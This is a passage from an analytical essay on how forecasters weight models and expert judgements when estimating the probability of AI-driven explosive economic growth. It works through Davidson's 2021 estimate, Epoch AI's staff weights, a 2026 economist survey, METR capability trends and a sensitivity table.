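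Using a fixed weight that differs from the best one by *d* adds *d*² × var(*y*₁ − *y*₂) to the variance. Equal weights therefore beat estimated ones when the estimate's standard error is larger than the distance between the best weight and 50%. In the example with errors of 1 and 1.5 points and no correlation, the best weight is 69%, so estimated weights do better only if their standard error is below 19 percentage points. By a rough calculation, that takes about five past forecasts. If the errors were 1 and 1.1 points, the best weight would be 55%, and it would take about 110. With 80-year forecasts that do not overlap, collecting five would take 400 years and collecting 110 would take 8,800 years.

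Error in estimating the weights may not be the whole explanation. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) emphasises the noise from fitting the component models. Two combinations of the same models must have surprisingly different weights before a test can show which is better. If that is so, a forecaster should not expect past data to distinguish a weight of 50% from one of 65%. *Forecast combinations* notes that this line of work contradicts Claeskens and colleagues on whether estimating the weights matters in very large samples, but growth forecasters do not have samples that large.

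The forecast combination puzzle gives some support for weighting a trend fit and a growth model equally, because estimation error is severe when the record is short. But the evidence comes mostly from forecasts with similar accuracy, over short horizons, for quantities that were soon measured. A simple average also gets worse if it includes many poor forecasts, so the result depends on which forecasts are counted separately. If the four trends described earlier are averaged with one growth model, the growth model gets a weight of 20%, but if the trends are counted as one group, it gets 50%.

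*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2015) suggests that part of the puzzle comes from confusing two aims of combining forecasts. Improvement means trying to beat every component, for instance by cancelling their errors, while adaptation means trying to do about as well as the best component without knowing in advance which one that is. A simple average is better suited to improvement. The two forecasts in the explosive growth case are mostly competing, so adaptation is the more relevant aim, and equal weights amount to a judgement that the two are equally likely to be right.

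The linear pool offers some protection when the aim is adaptation. If the model that turns out best has weight *w*, the pool gives every outcome at least *w* times the density that model gave it. The pool's log score can therefore be at most log(1/*w*) below that model's, which is 0.7 for a weight of 50%, 1.6 for 20% and 4.6 for 1%. The same limit applies to the total score over a century if the forecaster pools the models' forecasts of the entire path. Cutting a model's weight from 50% to 20% adds little risk, but cutting it to a fraction of 1% because of past scores adds a lot.

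### A record with one or two changes of regime

Because the historical record holds only one or two jumps in growth, the weight on a model of such jumps can depend on a single observation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a record has twelve periods. In eleven of them a steady-growth model leads a model that allows jumps by 0.5 in log score. In the twelfth, growth jumps, and the jump model gives that outcome a higher density than the steady model does. These are the weights on the jump model:

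| Jump model's density in the twelfth period, relative to the steady model's | Bayesian model averaging | Optimal pool |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.4% | 0% |
| 10 times | 4% | 11% |
| 100 times | 29% | 20% |
| 1,000 times | 80% | 21% |
| 1 million times | 99.98% | 21% |

Whether the right row is 10 times or a million times depends on how thin the steady model's tail is, which the data cannot determine. That choice can move the Bayesian model averaging weight from almost zero to almost full. The optimal pool changes less, since one good prediction in twelve cannot outweigh eleven worse ones, but its 21% weight still comes from one event. If the record starts after the industrial revolution, it leaves out that event and the weight is zero.

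The scores above also measure only how well a model predicts the next period, while the forecaster wants to know which model is better over 75 years. A model can be good at one and bad at the other. Yao and colleagues found that their estimate of a model's accuracy was poor when there were fewer than five observations per parameter. Roodman's power law has at least four parameters, so it would need at least 20 observations, but there have been only four separate 80-year spans since 1700.

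Recent research on combining distributions does not overcome this lack of data. *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (2025) combines 90 methods of forecasting rare, large losses, using 1,800 forecast dates for the FTSE 100, an index of British shares. The most flexible version has 178 weights, and the paper adds a penalty on extreme weights to keep the estimates stable. Growth forecasters have fewer models to combine, but they also have far fewer than 1,800 dates from which to estimate weights.

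*Outcome-dependent density combination by mixture Bayesian predictive synthesis* (2026) lets the weights differ across outcomes, so that one model can determine the middle of the combined distribution and another the tails. For growth, a trend fit could cover rates near 3% and a growth model rates above 30%, but the method has to learn the weights for each range from outcomes in or near it. In one of the paper's examples, a restricted version took its tails from a baseline distribution instead of from the second forecaster. With no observations of growth above 30%, the weights there would come almost entirely from the forecaster's initial assumptions.

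Scoring the models only on extreme years does not solve the problem either. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) points out that simply weighting the log score in favour of some outcomes makes it improper, meaning that honest probabilities no longer get the best expected score. Such a rule would reward a model that exaggerated the chance of extreme growth. The paper also reports a 2023 finding, consistent with the older results, that a simple average of a small, well-chosen group of forecasters did at least as well as more complex weights.

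### What a year of growth can show

Suppose that a growth model gives a 50% chance that explosive growth starts within 75 years, with the same chance every year, and that a trend fit gives it no chance. The yearly chance is then 0.9%. If both start with a weight of 50%, a year of ordinary growth lowers the growth model's weight to 49.8%. Ten such years lower it to 47.7%, and 25 years to 44.2%. Each ordinary year is therefore very weak evidence against the growth model.

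Models that predict a gradual speedup are easier to test, depending on how fast the speedup is. Suppose that random shocks to yearly GWP growth have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and that the trend fit predicts 3%. If one of the two models is right, its average lead in log score is the squared gap between the predictions, divided by twice the variance. The table shows how long the evidence would usually take to reach odds of 20 to 1:

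| Growth predicted by the rival model | Average lead per year | Years to reach 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | 0.02 | 150 |
| 4% | 0.22 | 13 |
| 5% | 0.89 | 3.4 |
| 10% | 10.9 | Less than 1 |

One year of 10% growth would favour the faster model by about 54,000 to 1 if the shocks follow a bell curve, and by about 500 to 1 under the fatter-tailed Student's *t* distribution used earlier. Either ratio is decisive unless the year is a rebound from a slump. Shocks that last several years would weaken the evidence, because consecutive years would partly repeat the same information.

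However, a growth model and a trend fit may predict the same growth until machines can do most work. In that case, both fit past GWP equally well, so no method that relies on it can change their weights. The useful observations are those for which the models make different predictions. If AI could do nearly every job and growth were still 3% ten years later, that would be strong evidence against the growth models that predict an early jump, but much weaker evidence against the small model described earlier, in which growth takes decades to speed up.

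Some disagreements should show up earlier. Growth in Jones and Tonetti's fast version starts at least 1.7 percentage points higher than in their slow version. With yearly shocks of 1.5 to 2 percentage points, five to eight years of US growth data would usually be enough to tell the two apart.

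## Weights set by judgement in published forecasts

Past data cannot settle the weights, so forecasters choose them by judgement, and few publish them. The forecasters described here put weights on forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, theories of growth, scenarios for AI progress, and the output of their own models, rather than on trend fits and growth models as a whole.

### Davidson's 30%

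In an appendix to his 2021 report, Davidson puts the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at about 30%. He defines explosive growth there as income per head growing by more than 30% a year for over ten years, rather than for a single year. Such growth would multiply income per head about fourteenfold.

He starts by asking what AI would have to be able to do for growth to take off. Growth models imply different answers, and he weights them in words instead of numbers. He puts limited weight on models in which growth takes off once capital's share of income passes a tipping point, because the tipping point disappears in more general versions of the same equations. He puts more weight on models in which growth takes off once machines can easily replace labour, and the most on models in which AI automates many tasks very quickly. From these he settles on a "virtual worker", meaning AI that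 can do any task a top human worker could do remotely. He calls this an extremely rough answer.

Growth might take a few decades to reach 30% after such AI arrives, so Davidson asks how likely a virtual worker is by 2080. He takes a weighted average of three forecasts:

| Forecast | Chance by 2080 | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra's estimate of when enough computing power will be affordable | 50% | 0.70 | 35.0 points |
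| Survey of AI experts | 45% | 0.15 | 6.8 points |
| Davidson's own estimate from the length of past AI research | 15% | 0.15 | 2.3 points |
| Weighted average | | | 44% |

Davidson rounds the result to 45%. The 50% in the top row is also a judgement. Cotra, then his colleague at Open Philanthropy, had a best guess of 70% for 2080, with a low estimate of 40% and a high one of 90%. Her forecast is itself a weighted combination, and Davidson chose a figure near her low estimate mostly because he gives less weight than she does to the routes in her framework on which AI arrives soonest. With her 70%, the average would have been 58%, which is 14 points higher than his result before rounding.

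Davidson next estimates the probability that a virtual worker would lead to explosive growth. He begins with a weight of 80% on idea-based theories, in which growth comes ultimately from research, and 20% on theories in which it comes from accumulating equipment or skills. He prefers idea-based theories because they explain both the long acceleration of growth and its steady rate since 1900. The other theories produce steady growth only if their parameters have exactly the right values, and studies that divide growth among its sources attribute most of it to better technology.

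Idea-based theories with realistic parameters imply that AI able to replace workers would cause explosive growth. Some of the rival theories imply it too, so he raises the 80% to 90%. He then cuts it back to 80%, because the models may fail in an economy where machines can entirely replace labour. This cut assumes that explosive growth would not happen if the models failed. If it still had a 50% chance in that case, the figure would be about 86%.

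He then allows a 25% chance that some unforeseen bottleneck prevents explosive growth, a question on which he says he did very little research. That leaves 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% given a virtual worker by 2080. Without one, he gives explosive growth a 2% chance, for instance through computer simulations of human brains, and says that 5–10% could also be reasonable. The total is

0.45 × 60% + 0.55 × 2% = 28.1%

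which he rounds to 30%. He had more confidence in the AI branch than the arithmetic shows. Asked for the 60% directly, he would have said about 75%, and the total would then have been 35%. He kept the lower figure and noted that it may be too low.

Davidson does not treat any of these numbers as firm. He writes that on another day his probability of explosive growth might be as low as 15% or as high as 60%. He claims only that explosive growth, continued steady growth and slowing growth each deserve more than 10%. He considers slowing growth the most likely outcome, at about 40%, because he puts 75% on theories in which growth slows as population growth does. He lowers the 75% to 65% in the case without a virtual worker, since weaker AI might still speed growth up a little.

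This calculation gives no trend fit a separate weight. The 12,000-year record affects the result by making Davidson more confident in idea-based theories, and the record since 1900 matters mostly in the branch without a virtual worker. A reader therefore cannot tell from the 30% how much he trusts the power law or his own growth-multiplier model.

Later writers have confused overall probabilities with conditional ones. Erdil and Besiroglu report Davidson's 30% as conditional on sufficiently advanced AI, but his conditional figure is 60%. Multiplying the 30% by his 45% chance of such AI would give 13.5% and count the doubt about AI twice. Karger and colleagues describe Erdil and Besiroglu's roughly 50% as conditional on AI that can replace most labour, but Erdil and Besiroglu give similar odds for the joint probability too.

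### Eight sets of weights at Epoch AI

In 2023 Epoch AI reviewed forecasts of when transformative or general AI would arrive, and eight of its staff assigned weights to them. The forecasts are now several years old, but the review prints each person's weights, so a reader can follow the whole procedure. Because the review covers only AI's arrival, its result could supply P(AI) in the formula for explosive growth, but not the probability of explosive growth given AI.

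Eight people each judged how likely it was that each model's assumptions and method were essentially accurate. Epoch AI rescaled each person's answers to sum to one, then averaged them across people.

| Forecast | Evidence it uses | Lowest and highest weight | Average weight | Chance of AI by 2050 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (Cotra) | Computing power, judged from the brain and evolution | 0.14–0.83 | 0.50 | 47% | 78% |
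| Semi-informative priors (Davidson) | Past years of research without success | 0.08–0.50 | 0.28 | 11% | 20% |
| Phase transitions | Spacing of past jumps in world growth | 0.04–0.29 | 0.16 | 8% | 21% |
| Whole brain emulation | When computers could simulate a brain | 0–0.07 | 0.03 | 25% | 88% |
| Insights | Share of the necessary discoveries already made | 0–0.15 | 0.03 | 8% | 15% |

The published linear pool of these forecasts gives 27% by 2050 and 54% by 2100, with a median of 2089. Applying the average weights directly to the table gives 29% and 51%. The small differences probably arise because Epoch AI fitted a smooth curve to each forecast before pooling. The printed individual weights average 0.52 for biological anchors and 0.14 for phase transitions, slightly different from the published averages. One model, biological anchors, contributes 39 of the 51 percentage points for 2100.

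Epoch AI describes its staff as split between people who weight inside-view and outside-view models equally and people who prefer inside-view ones, but the individual weights vary more widely. The inside-view models in the list are biological anchors and whole brain emulation. Three people gave them between 71% and 83% of the weight, four gave them between 41% and 50%, and one gave them 21%.

Rescaling the weights to sum to one hides how much the staff trusted the models as a group. Suppose one person thinks each of the five models has a 20% chance of being essentially accurate, and another thinks each has a 5% chance. After rescaling, both give every model a weight of 0.2. If at most one model can be accurate, the second person believes there is a 75% chance that none is, but this doubt has no effect on the pooled forecast.

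Epoch AI used different pooling rules for models and for people's judgements. It pooled the models linearly because each starts from different assumptions, which makes them rivals. It weighted people's judgements separately:

- 0.40 for Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a strong record
- 0.23 for Metaculus
- 0.17 for Cotra's personal forecast
- 0.12 for Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy
- 0.08 for a survey of AI researchers

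Because the forecasters had already considered many kinds of evidence, Epoch AI took the weighted geometric mean of their odds, as forecasting practice recommends for such judgements. This gives 57% by 2050 and 88% by 2100. An ordinary weighted average of the published probabilities would give 57% and 85%. The choice of method makes little difference here because the forecasters roughly agreed.

The median is 2045 for the judgement-based forecasts and 2089 for the model-based ones. Epoch AI did not merge the two. It describes the models as roughly what someone might use to form a starting opinion, and the judgements as roughly what they might believe after considering everything. Merging them would have counted some evidence twice. For example, Cotra's model has a median of 2052, and she derived her personal forecast, which has a median of 2040, from an updated version of that model. Staff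 who weighted her model highly also tended to weight her personal forecast highly.

### Scenario weights in the 2026 survey

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked respondents to weight their own forecasts by giving a probability for each of three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. Each respondent then forecast growth overall and under each scenario. In the slow scenario, AI assists people and can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The scenarios describe only what AI can do, so respondents had to judge separately how widely people would use it.

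The survey makes it possible to check whether the overall forecasts match the weighted ones. For the 69 economists, the figures for yearly growth of the American economy from 2025 to 2029 are:

| Scenario | Average probability | Median growth forecast | Probability × growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.77 |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% | 1.23 |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% | 0.46 |
| Sum | 100% | | 2.47% |

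Economists' median overall forecast was 2.5%, which almost exactly matches the calculated figure. This agreement is weaker evidence of careful thought than it looks, because the researchers checked for conditional forecasts that were inconsistent with the overall one and invited those respondents to revise their answers. The calculation also combines average probabilities with median growth rates, which need not give the median of the combined distribution.

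The spread of the forecasts is a harder test, because a person's overall uncertainty must be large enough to include their uncertainty under each scenario. For example, suppose someone gives rapid progress a 30% chance and, in that case, a standard deviation of 3 points for growth. Rapid progress alone then adds 0.3 × 3² = 2.7 to the variance of their overall forecast, so its standard deviation must be at least 1.6 points. The researchers fitted a probability curve to each respondent's answers and found such contradictions in 11–21% of the economists' forecasts, depending on the question and the horizon. They left those forecasts out of the analysis of disagreement. Some of the contradictions may come from the shape of the curves, which the researchers chose. Superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate forecasting record, tended to contradict themselves less often than the economists,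 and the general public more often.

The researchers then divided the variance in the economists' forecasts for 2030 growth into four parts:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about the scenarios | 0.3% |

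By this measure, disagreement about AI's economic effects is roughly 50 times as large as disagreement about its progress. The researchers note that two people may have imagined different abilities under the same scenario, in which case some of the 16.1% is disagreement about what AI can do.

Uncertainty about the scenario accounts for 0.3% of the variance in this survey because the economists' growth forecasts differ by only 1.3 points between the slow and rapid scenarios. If rapid progress meant 30% growth, with the same 14% probability and the same spread within each scenario, that share would be about 98%. The probability of the rapid scenario therefore matters much more to someone who expects explosive growth from advanced AI than it does to these economists.

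The survey is also a weak guide to explosive growth because of how the researchers analysed the answers. They capped growth at 10% when calculating the variance, to keep a few extreme answers from dominating, and fitted bell curves to each person's growth forecasts. Both choices are reasonable for ordinary growth but remove or thin out the upper tail.

Karger and colleagues combined the economists' forecasts in two ways. Their main results use the median of all the 10th percentiles, the median of all the 50th percentiles, and so on. To show disagreement, they used a linear pool of the fitted curves. The 90th percentile for 2050 growth under rapid progress is 7.0% by the first method and 8.4% by the linear pool, because the pool keeps more of the unusual answers.

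The respondents were younger and more often European than the invited economists, so the researchers gave extra weight to economists from under-represented groups. These weights correct for who answered and do not measure whose forecast deserves more trust.

### Models and their authors' second thoughts

Some forecasters publish a model's output and their own opinion side by side. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will reach milestones such as the Automated Coder, which could replace all the human programmers at a leading AI company. The Automated Coder has narrower abilities than Davidson's virtual worker, and the model doesn't forecast economic growth. But its forecasts could help set the probability that advanced AI arrives in time.

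With the parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the model gave a median date of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. He moved his own median to mid-2032 and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. His two main reasons were that the model might contain unknown mistakes and that it assumes the supply of training data will keep pace with better algorithms. But he expected faster progress after the Automated Coder than the model projected. He raised the chance that superintelligence (AI much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks) follows within three years from 43% to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip-making and of the wider economy.

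Lifland allowed for mistakes because of his experience with the group's earlier model, which had put a similar milestone in December 2028. He had moved his own median to 2030, and the new model, with his median parameters, gave December 2031. He took this as a sign that his adjustment had been right, but neither date had arrived, so his evidence was a revised model from the same team. The revision shows how large model error can be. The median moved three to five years, more because of changes to the model than because of new data, and part of the change came from fixing a bug.

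Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on the same model, kept its median but widened the range in both directions. His intuition and some private information favoured earlier dates, while caution about the model favoured later ones. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he then moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months because of new evidence. Lifland's median moved earlier by a similar amount, which undid much of the delay he had added by judgement.

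In a later 2026 update, the AI Futures Project changed how the model estimates the AI ability needed for the Automated Coder. Each forecaster now assigns weights to three methods, and the model combines the results. The methods extrapolate the length of coding task that AI can complete, the revenue of the leading AI company, and how much AI speeds up programmers. The programmer speedup gets the most weight, because the forecasters have a clearer idea of what speedup would correspond to an Automated Coder and think its growth is closer to exponential. The length of coding tasks is easier to measure, but they are unsure what length would be enough, or whether any finite length would be.

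All three methods gave similar dates, so the weights made little difference. Kokotajlo took the agreement as a reason to be slightly more confident. But he and his colleagues chose the inputs for all three methods and ran them through the same model. They acknowledge that they may have chosen numbers that confirmed their existing views.

Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model was too confident. It gave the Automated Coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he lowered these to 60% and 80%. A linear pool would give the same result with 80% weight on the model and 20% on another view that gave 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2035, or with 70% weight on the model and 30% on a view that gave 37% and 57%. An adjustment like this therefore puts some weight on a view outside the model, but a reader cannot work out how much without knowing what that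 view is.

The adjusted forecasts also changed meaning during the year. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, defines "all-things-considered" forecasts as forecasts of what will happen in the world. In the later update, the forecasters said they had not thought much about deliberate slowdowns, such as government limits on AI, and some had assumed there would be none. Their forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as technically possible, so a growth forecast that uses them as P(AI) needs a separate allowance for the chance of a slowdown.

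### Why one forecast got more weight than another

Davidson and Epoch AI both weighted Cotra's framework and Davidson's semi-informative priors. Davidson gave Cotra's framework 4.7 times the weight of the priors (0.7 against 0.15), and Epoch AI's staff gave it 1.8 times the weight on average. In its review, Epoch AI explains this preference only in general terms, saying that its staff favoured inside-view methods. Davidson gives no reason for his two weights. His 30% estimate also depends on a second set of weights, which puts 80% on idea-based theories, and he argues for that 80% at length.

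The stated reasons for a weight usually explain its rank but not its size. Epoch AI's staff gave less weight to whole brain emulation because current AI has little to do with simulating brains and its projections of computing power had proved wrong. Both are good reasons to weight it below biological anchors, but they would fit a weight of 0.03 or 0.10 equally well.

Past accuracy influenced some of the weights given to forecasters but hardly any of the weights given to models. Samotsvety and Metaculus got high weights partly because Epoch AI's staff knew their records and trusted them. Those records come from questions that resolved within a few years, and Epoch AI points out that Metaculus's accuracy on long-range questions about AI is unknown. Davidson instead based his weights for growth theories on how well each theory explains past growth.

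The forecasters corrected for possible model error in different ways. Davidson cut the probability of explosive growth given advanced AI from 90% to 80%, while Kokotajlo left his median unchanged and widened the range. Lifland widened the range and also moved his median later. He justifies the later date by noting that the earlier model erred towards early dates. Widening the range is easier to justify than moving the median when there is no evidence about the direction of the error.

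## How far the published probabilities move with the weights

Suppose a forecaster moves weight *w* from model *j* to model *i*, and the two models give an event the probabilities *p*ⱼ and *p*ᵢ. A linear pool then changes by

*w* × (*p*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ)

In the toy case, the trend fit gave explosive growth a 1% probability and the growth model gave it 30%, so moving 0.1 of the weight from the trend fit to the growth model raises the combined probability by 2.9 percentage points. A forecaster can ignore how weight is split between models that nearly agree, and should take most care over the split between models that differ widely.

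Davidson and Epoch AI published their inputs as well as their results, so anyone can change a weight and recalculate the results. Neither of them published the recalculated figures below.

### Davidson's estimate as a formula

Davidson's calculation has four inputs:

P = *q* × *m* × (1 − *b*) + (1 − *q*) × *u*

Here *q* is the chance of a virtual worker by 2080, *m* is the chance that it tends to drive explosive growth, *b* is the chance that an unforeseen bottleneck stops that growth, and *u* is the chance of explosive growth without a virtual worker. With his values of 45%, 80%, 25% and 2%, P is 28.1%.

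P is a weighted average of 60%, with weight *q*, and 2%, with weight 1 − *q*, so each 10-point increase in *q* raises P by 5.8 percentage points.

His weights on the three arrival forecasts matter less than the forecasts themselves. Whatever the weights, *q* stays between 15% and 50%, the lowest and highest of the three forecasts, and P stays between 11% and 31%. If he had weighted Cotra's framework and his own estimate from past research in the 1.8 to 1 ratio of Epoch AI's staff, *q* would have been 39% and P 24%. If he had kept his weights but accepted Cotra's high estimate of 90% instead of his own reading of 50%, *q* would have been 72% and P 44%.

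P varies more if a forecaster relies on a single source for *q*. Davidson's low, central and high estimates from past research, 4%, 15% and 30% by 2080, give a P of 4%, 11% and 19%. Cotra's, 40%, 70% and 90%, give 25%, 43% and 54%. With the other inputs fixed, P falls to 15%, the lowest answer Davidson thought he might give on another day, when *q* is 22%. It reaches 60%, his highest, only when *q* is 100%, so to give that answer he would have to be certain that the AI will arrive in time, or change his mind about *m* or *b*.

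The formula has no separate term for a trend fit. Suppose a forecaster added one, giving it 20% of the weight and Davidson's 28% estimate the other 80%. The models fitted to data since 1900 give explosive growth practically no chance, so including one would lower the forecast from 28% by almost 6 percentage points. The growth-multiplier model gives about a 50% chance by 2100 and would raise the forecast by about 4 points. Roodman's power law gives more than 90% and would raise it by at least 12. Whether the forecast rises or falls therefore depends on which historical trend the forecaster picks.

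### Eight sets of weights on one table

Eight people at Epoch AI weighted the same five forecasts, so their results differ only because of the weights. Applying each person's published weights to the forecasts for 2100 gives chances of transformative or general AI ranging from 33% to 68%, with the other six results between 44% and 66%.

Most of the spread comes from the weight on biological anchors, which was 0.14 for the person with the lowest result and 0.83 for the person with the highest. Biological anchors gives a probability of 78%, while semi-informative priors, phase transitions and the insights model give between 15% and 21%. The division of weight among those three is not worth arguing about, because moving the whole average weight on semi-informative priors, 0.28, to phase transitions would add only 0.3 percentage points.

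These figures describe AI's arrival, but they can serve as *q*. Davidson's cut-off is 2080, and the table has columns only for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Linear interpolation between each person's 2050 and 2100 results puts *q* for 2080 between 26% and 57%, so P ranges from 17% to 35%.

The probabilities in Epoch AI's table are much more sensitive to the weights than to the aggregation method, contrary to its remark that the method affects its combined timelines more. With the average weights, the linear pool and the geometric mean of odds both give 51% by 2100. Switching from one to the other changes each individual's result by less than two points, while the choice of weights changes it by up to 35.

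The linear pool and the geometric mean agree for 2100 because the main forecasts are about equally far from 50%, at 78% and roughly 20%. For 2050 all five forecasts are below 50%, and the geometric mean is 24%, compared with 29% for the linear pool. The two rules differ by at most about five points for any one person's weights, but the results range from 16% to 41% from person to person.

The remark is more plausible for dates. Averaging the five median dates gives 2102 at the earliest, compared with 2089 for the published linear pool. The true average could be centuries later, because Epoch AI gives two of the medians only as "after 2100" and another as "after 3000". The pooling rule would also matter a lot if one of the forecast probabilities were close to zero, as it is for the post-1900 growth models.

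The choice of forecast group has a larger effect than the choice of pooling rule. Read in the same way, the published pools for 2080 give 43% for the five models, close to Davidson's 45%, and 76% for the five judgement-based forecasts. P is 27% with the models and 46% with the judgement-based forecasts.

### What recent AI evidence does to the arrival input

The arrival forecasts behind these calculations date from 2023 or earlier. Many newer forecasts have also turned out too slow. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

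METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. At that pace, time horizons would pass 2,000 hours, about a working year, in 22 months.

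Measurement errors would have little effect on this. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, but that is only about four months of progress.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a stronger objection using data on AI's performance in real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal time horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed at 33 times, AI's performance in real work would be about 18 months behind its performance on the benchmark.

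More importantly, Naam finds that the gap is growing. Dividing 27 hours by 33 gives a real-work horizon of about 50 minutes. That horizon would have to double eleven times to reach a working year. It would fail to reach that length by 2080 only if each doubling took almost five years, 16 times as long as METR measures. His data are therefore a good reason to doubt forecasts for 2027 or 2028, but a much weaker reason to keep *q* low.

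A better reason for doubt is that long tasks with checkable answers may not represent all remote work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training by trial and error works best when a computer can check the answer, which is hard for tasks such as choosing a research direction. Davidson's virtual worker would also have to do that kind of work.

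METR has also studied whether AI is speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a central estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current speedup to AI but calls that figure a guess, and outsiders can't easily check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

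Ajeya Cotra, whose framework has the largest weight in both combinations, considers this the most important news about AI risk in years. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she reasons that doubling overall progress requires making researchers much more than twice as fast, because progress also depends on computing power and new ideas get harder to find. She estimates that researchers are about ten times as fast, with wide uncertainty, which is close to the 12 times that Anthropic staff informally report. She argues that the result, taken at face value, points to much earlier arrival than most outside researchers had forecast.

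Someone who already expected advanced AI by the 2030s has little reason to change *q* after this evidence, because a shift from 2032 to 2028 barely changes the chance of arrival before 2080, but someone who started from 45%, as Davidson did in 2021, has to change it a lot. His estimate from past research also needs a smaller weight, since it is based on years without success and doesn't account for how close AI has come. Moving its whole weight of 0.15 to Cotra's framework, still at 50%, would add 5 percentage points to *q* and 3 to P.

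Three current forecasts give a range for *q*:

- Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. They had expected a slower speedup than METR found, and that surprise was the largest single reason for their new dates.
- Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the review of explosive growth, has a median of 2040 for full automation, according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.
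- A panel of experts and superforecasters has a median of 2050, according to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The panel forecast AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks for no more than five times the cost. It answered in April and May 2026, before METR's November findings.

None of the three gives a probability for 2080, so deriving *q* from them requires an assumption about the years after the median. If the yearly chance of arrival stays constant, a median of 2050 implies a 79% chance by 2080. If the odds of arrival grow in proportion to the time elapsed, which means the yearly chance falls the longer AI takes to arrive, the figure is 69%. Under the same two assumptions, Erdil's median implies 93% and 79%. Even under the second, more cautious assumption, a 35% chance before 2028 implies 96% by 2080.

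These definitions only loosely match Davidson's virtual worker. The panel's is easier to meet than his, and Erdil's "full automation" is harder, because it presumably includes physical work. Lifland and his co-authors also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If there were a 10% chance that governments or companies held such AI back until after 2080, their 96% probability would fall to 87%.

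### When arrival is nearly certain

As *q* approaches 100%, the case without AI drops out of the formula and P approaches *m* × (1 − *b*), which is 60% with Davidson's values. P is already 57% when *q* is 95%, so further evidence that AI will arrive in time can add only 3 points. P then depends almost entirely on *m* and *b*.

A 10-point change in *m* moves P by 3.4 points when *q* is 45% and by 7.1 points when *q* is 95%. The same change in *b* moves P by 3.6 and 7.6 points. The chance of explosive growth without AI, *u*, matters less as *q* rises. Raising *u* from 2% to 10% adds 4.4 points to P in Davidson's original calculation but only 0.4 when *q* is 95%.

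This table shows the results, with *u* at 2% throughout. The dates behind the Epoch AI rows come from a straight line. The last five rows keep *q* at 95% to show the effect of the other inputs.

| Inputs | AI in time (*q*) | Explosive growth given AI, *m* × (1 − *b*) | Explosive growth by 2100 (P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2021 | 45% | 60% | 28% |
| His estimates from past research: low, central, high | 4%, 15%, 30% | 60% | 4%, 11%, 19% |
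| Cotra's earlier estimates: low, central, high | 40%, 70%, 90% | 60% | 25%, 43%, 54% |
| Epoch AI staff, lowest and highest | 26%, 57% | 60% | 17%, 35% |
| Epoch AI's pool of models | 43% | 60% | 27% |
| Epoch AI's pool of judgements | 76% | 60% | 46% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | 69–79% | 60% | 42–48% |
| Erdil's median, 2026 | 79–93% | 60% | 48–56% |
| Lifland and colleagues, 2026, low end | 96% | 60% | 58% |
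| No unforeseen bottleneck (*b* = 0) | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| Bottleneck twice as likely (*b* = 50%) | 95% | 40% | 38% |
| Davidson's direct guess | 95% | 75% | 71% |
| Erdil and Besiroglu's range | 95% | 33–66% | 31–63% |
| A sceptic's 5% (invented) | 95% | 5% | 5% |

The last five rows range from 5% to 76%, a wider spread than changing *q* produces. A sceptical economist could accept every recent forecast of AI progress and still put the probability of explosive growth at 5%.

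The two inputs that now matter most have the least data behind them. Davidson did derive *m* from his weights on growth theories, so we can see how much those weights matter. If he had weighted idea-based theories and their rivals equally, and adjusted the result in the same proportions as before, *m* would have been 67%. P would then fall from 28% to 24% in the original calculation, and from 57% to 48% when *q* is 95%. A large change in his view of growth theory would therefore affect P less than doubling *b*, a number he barely investigated.

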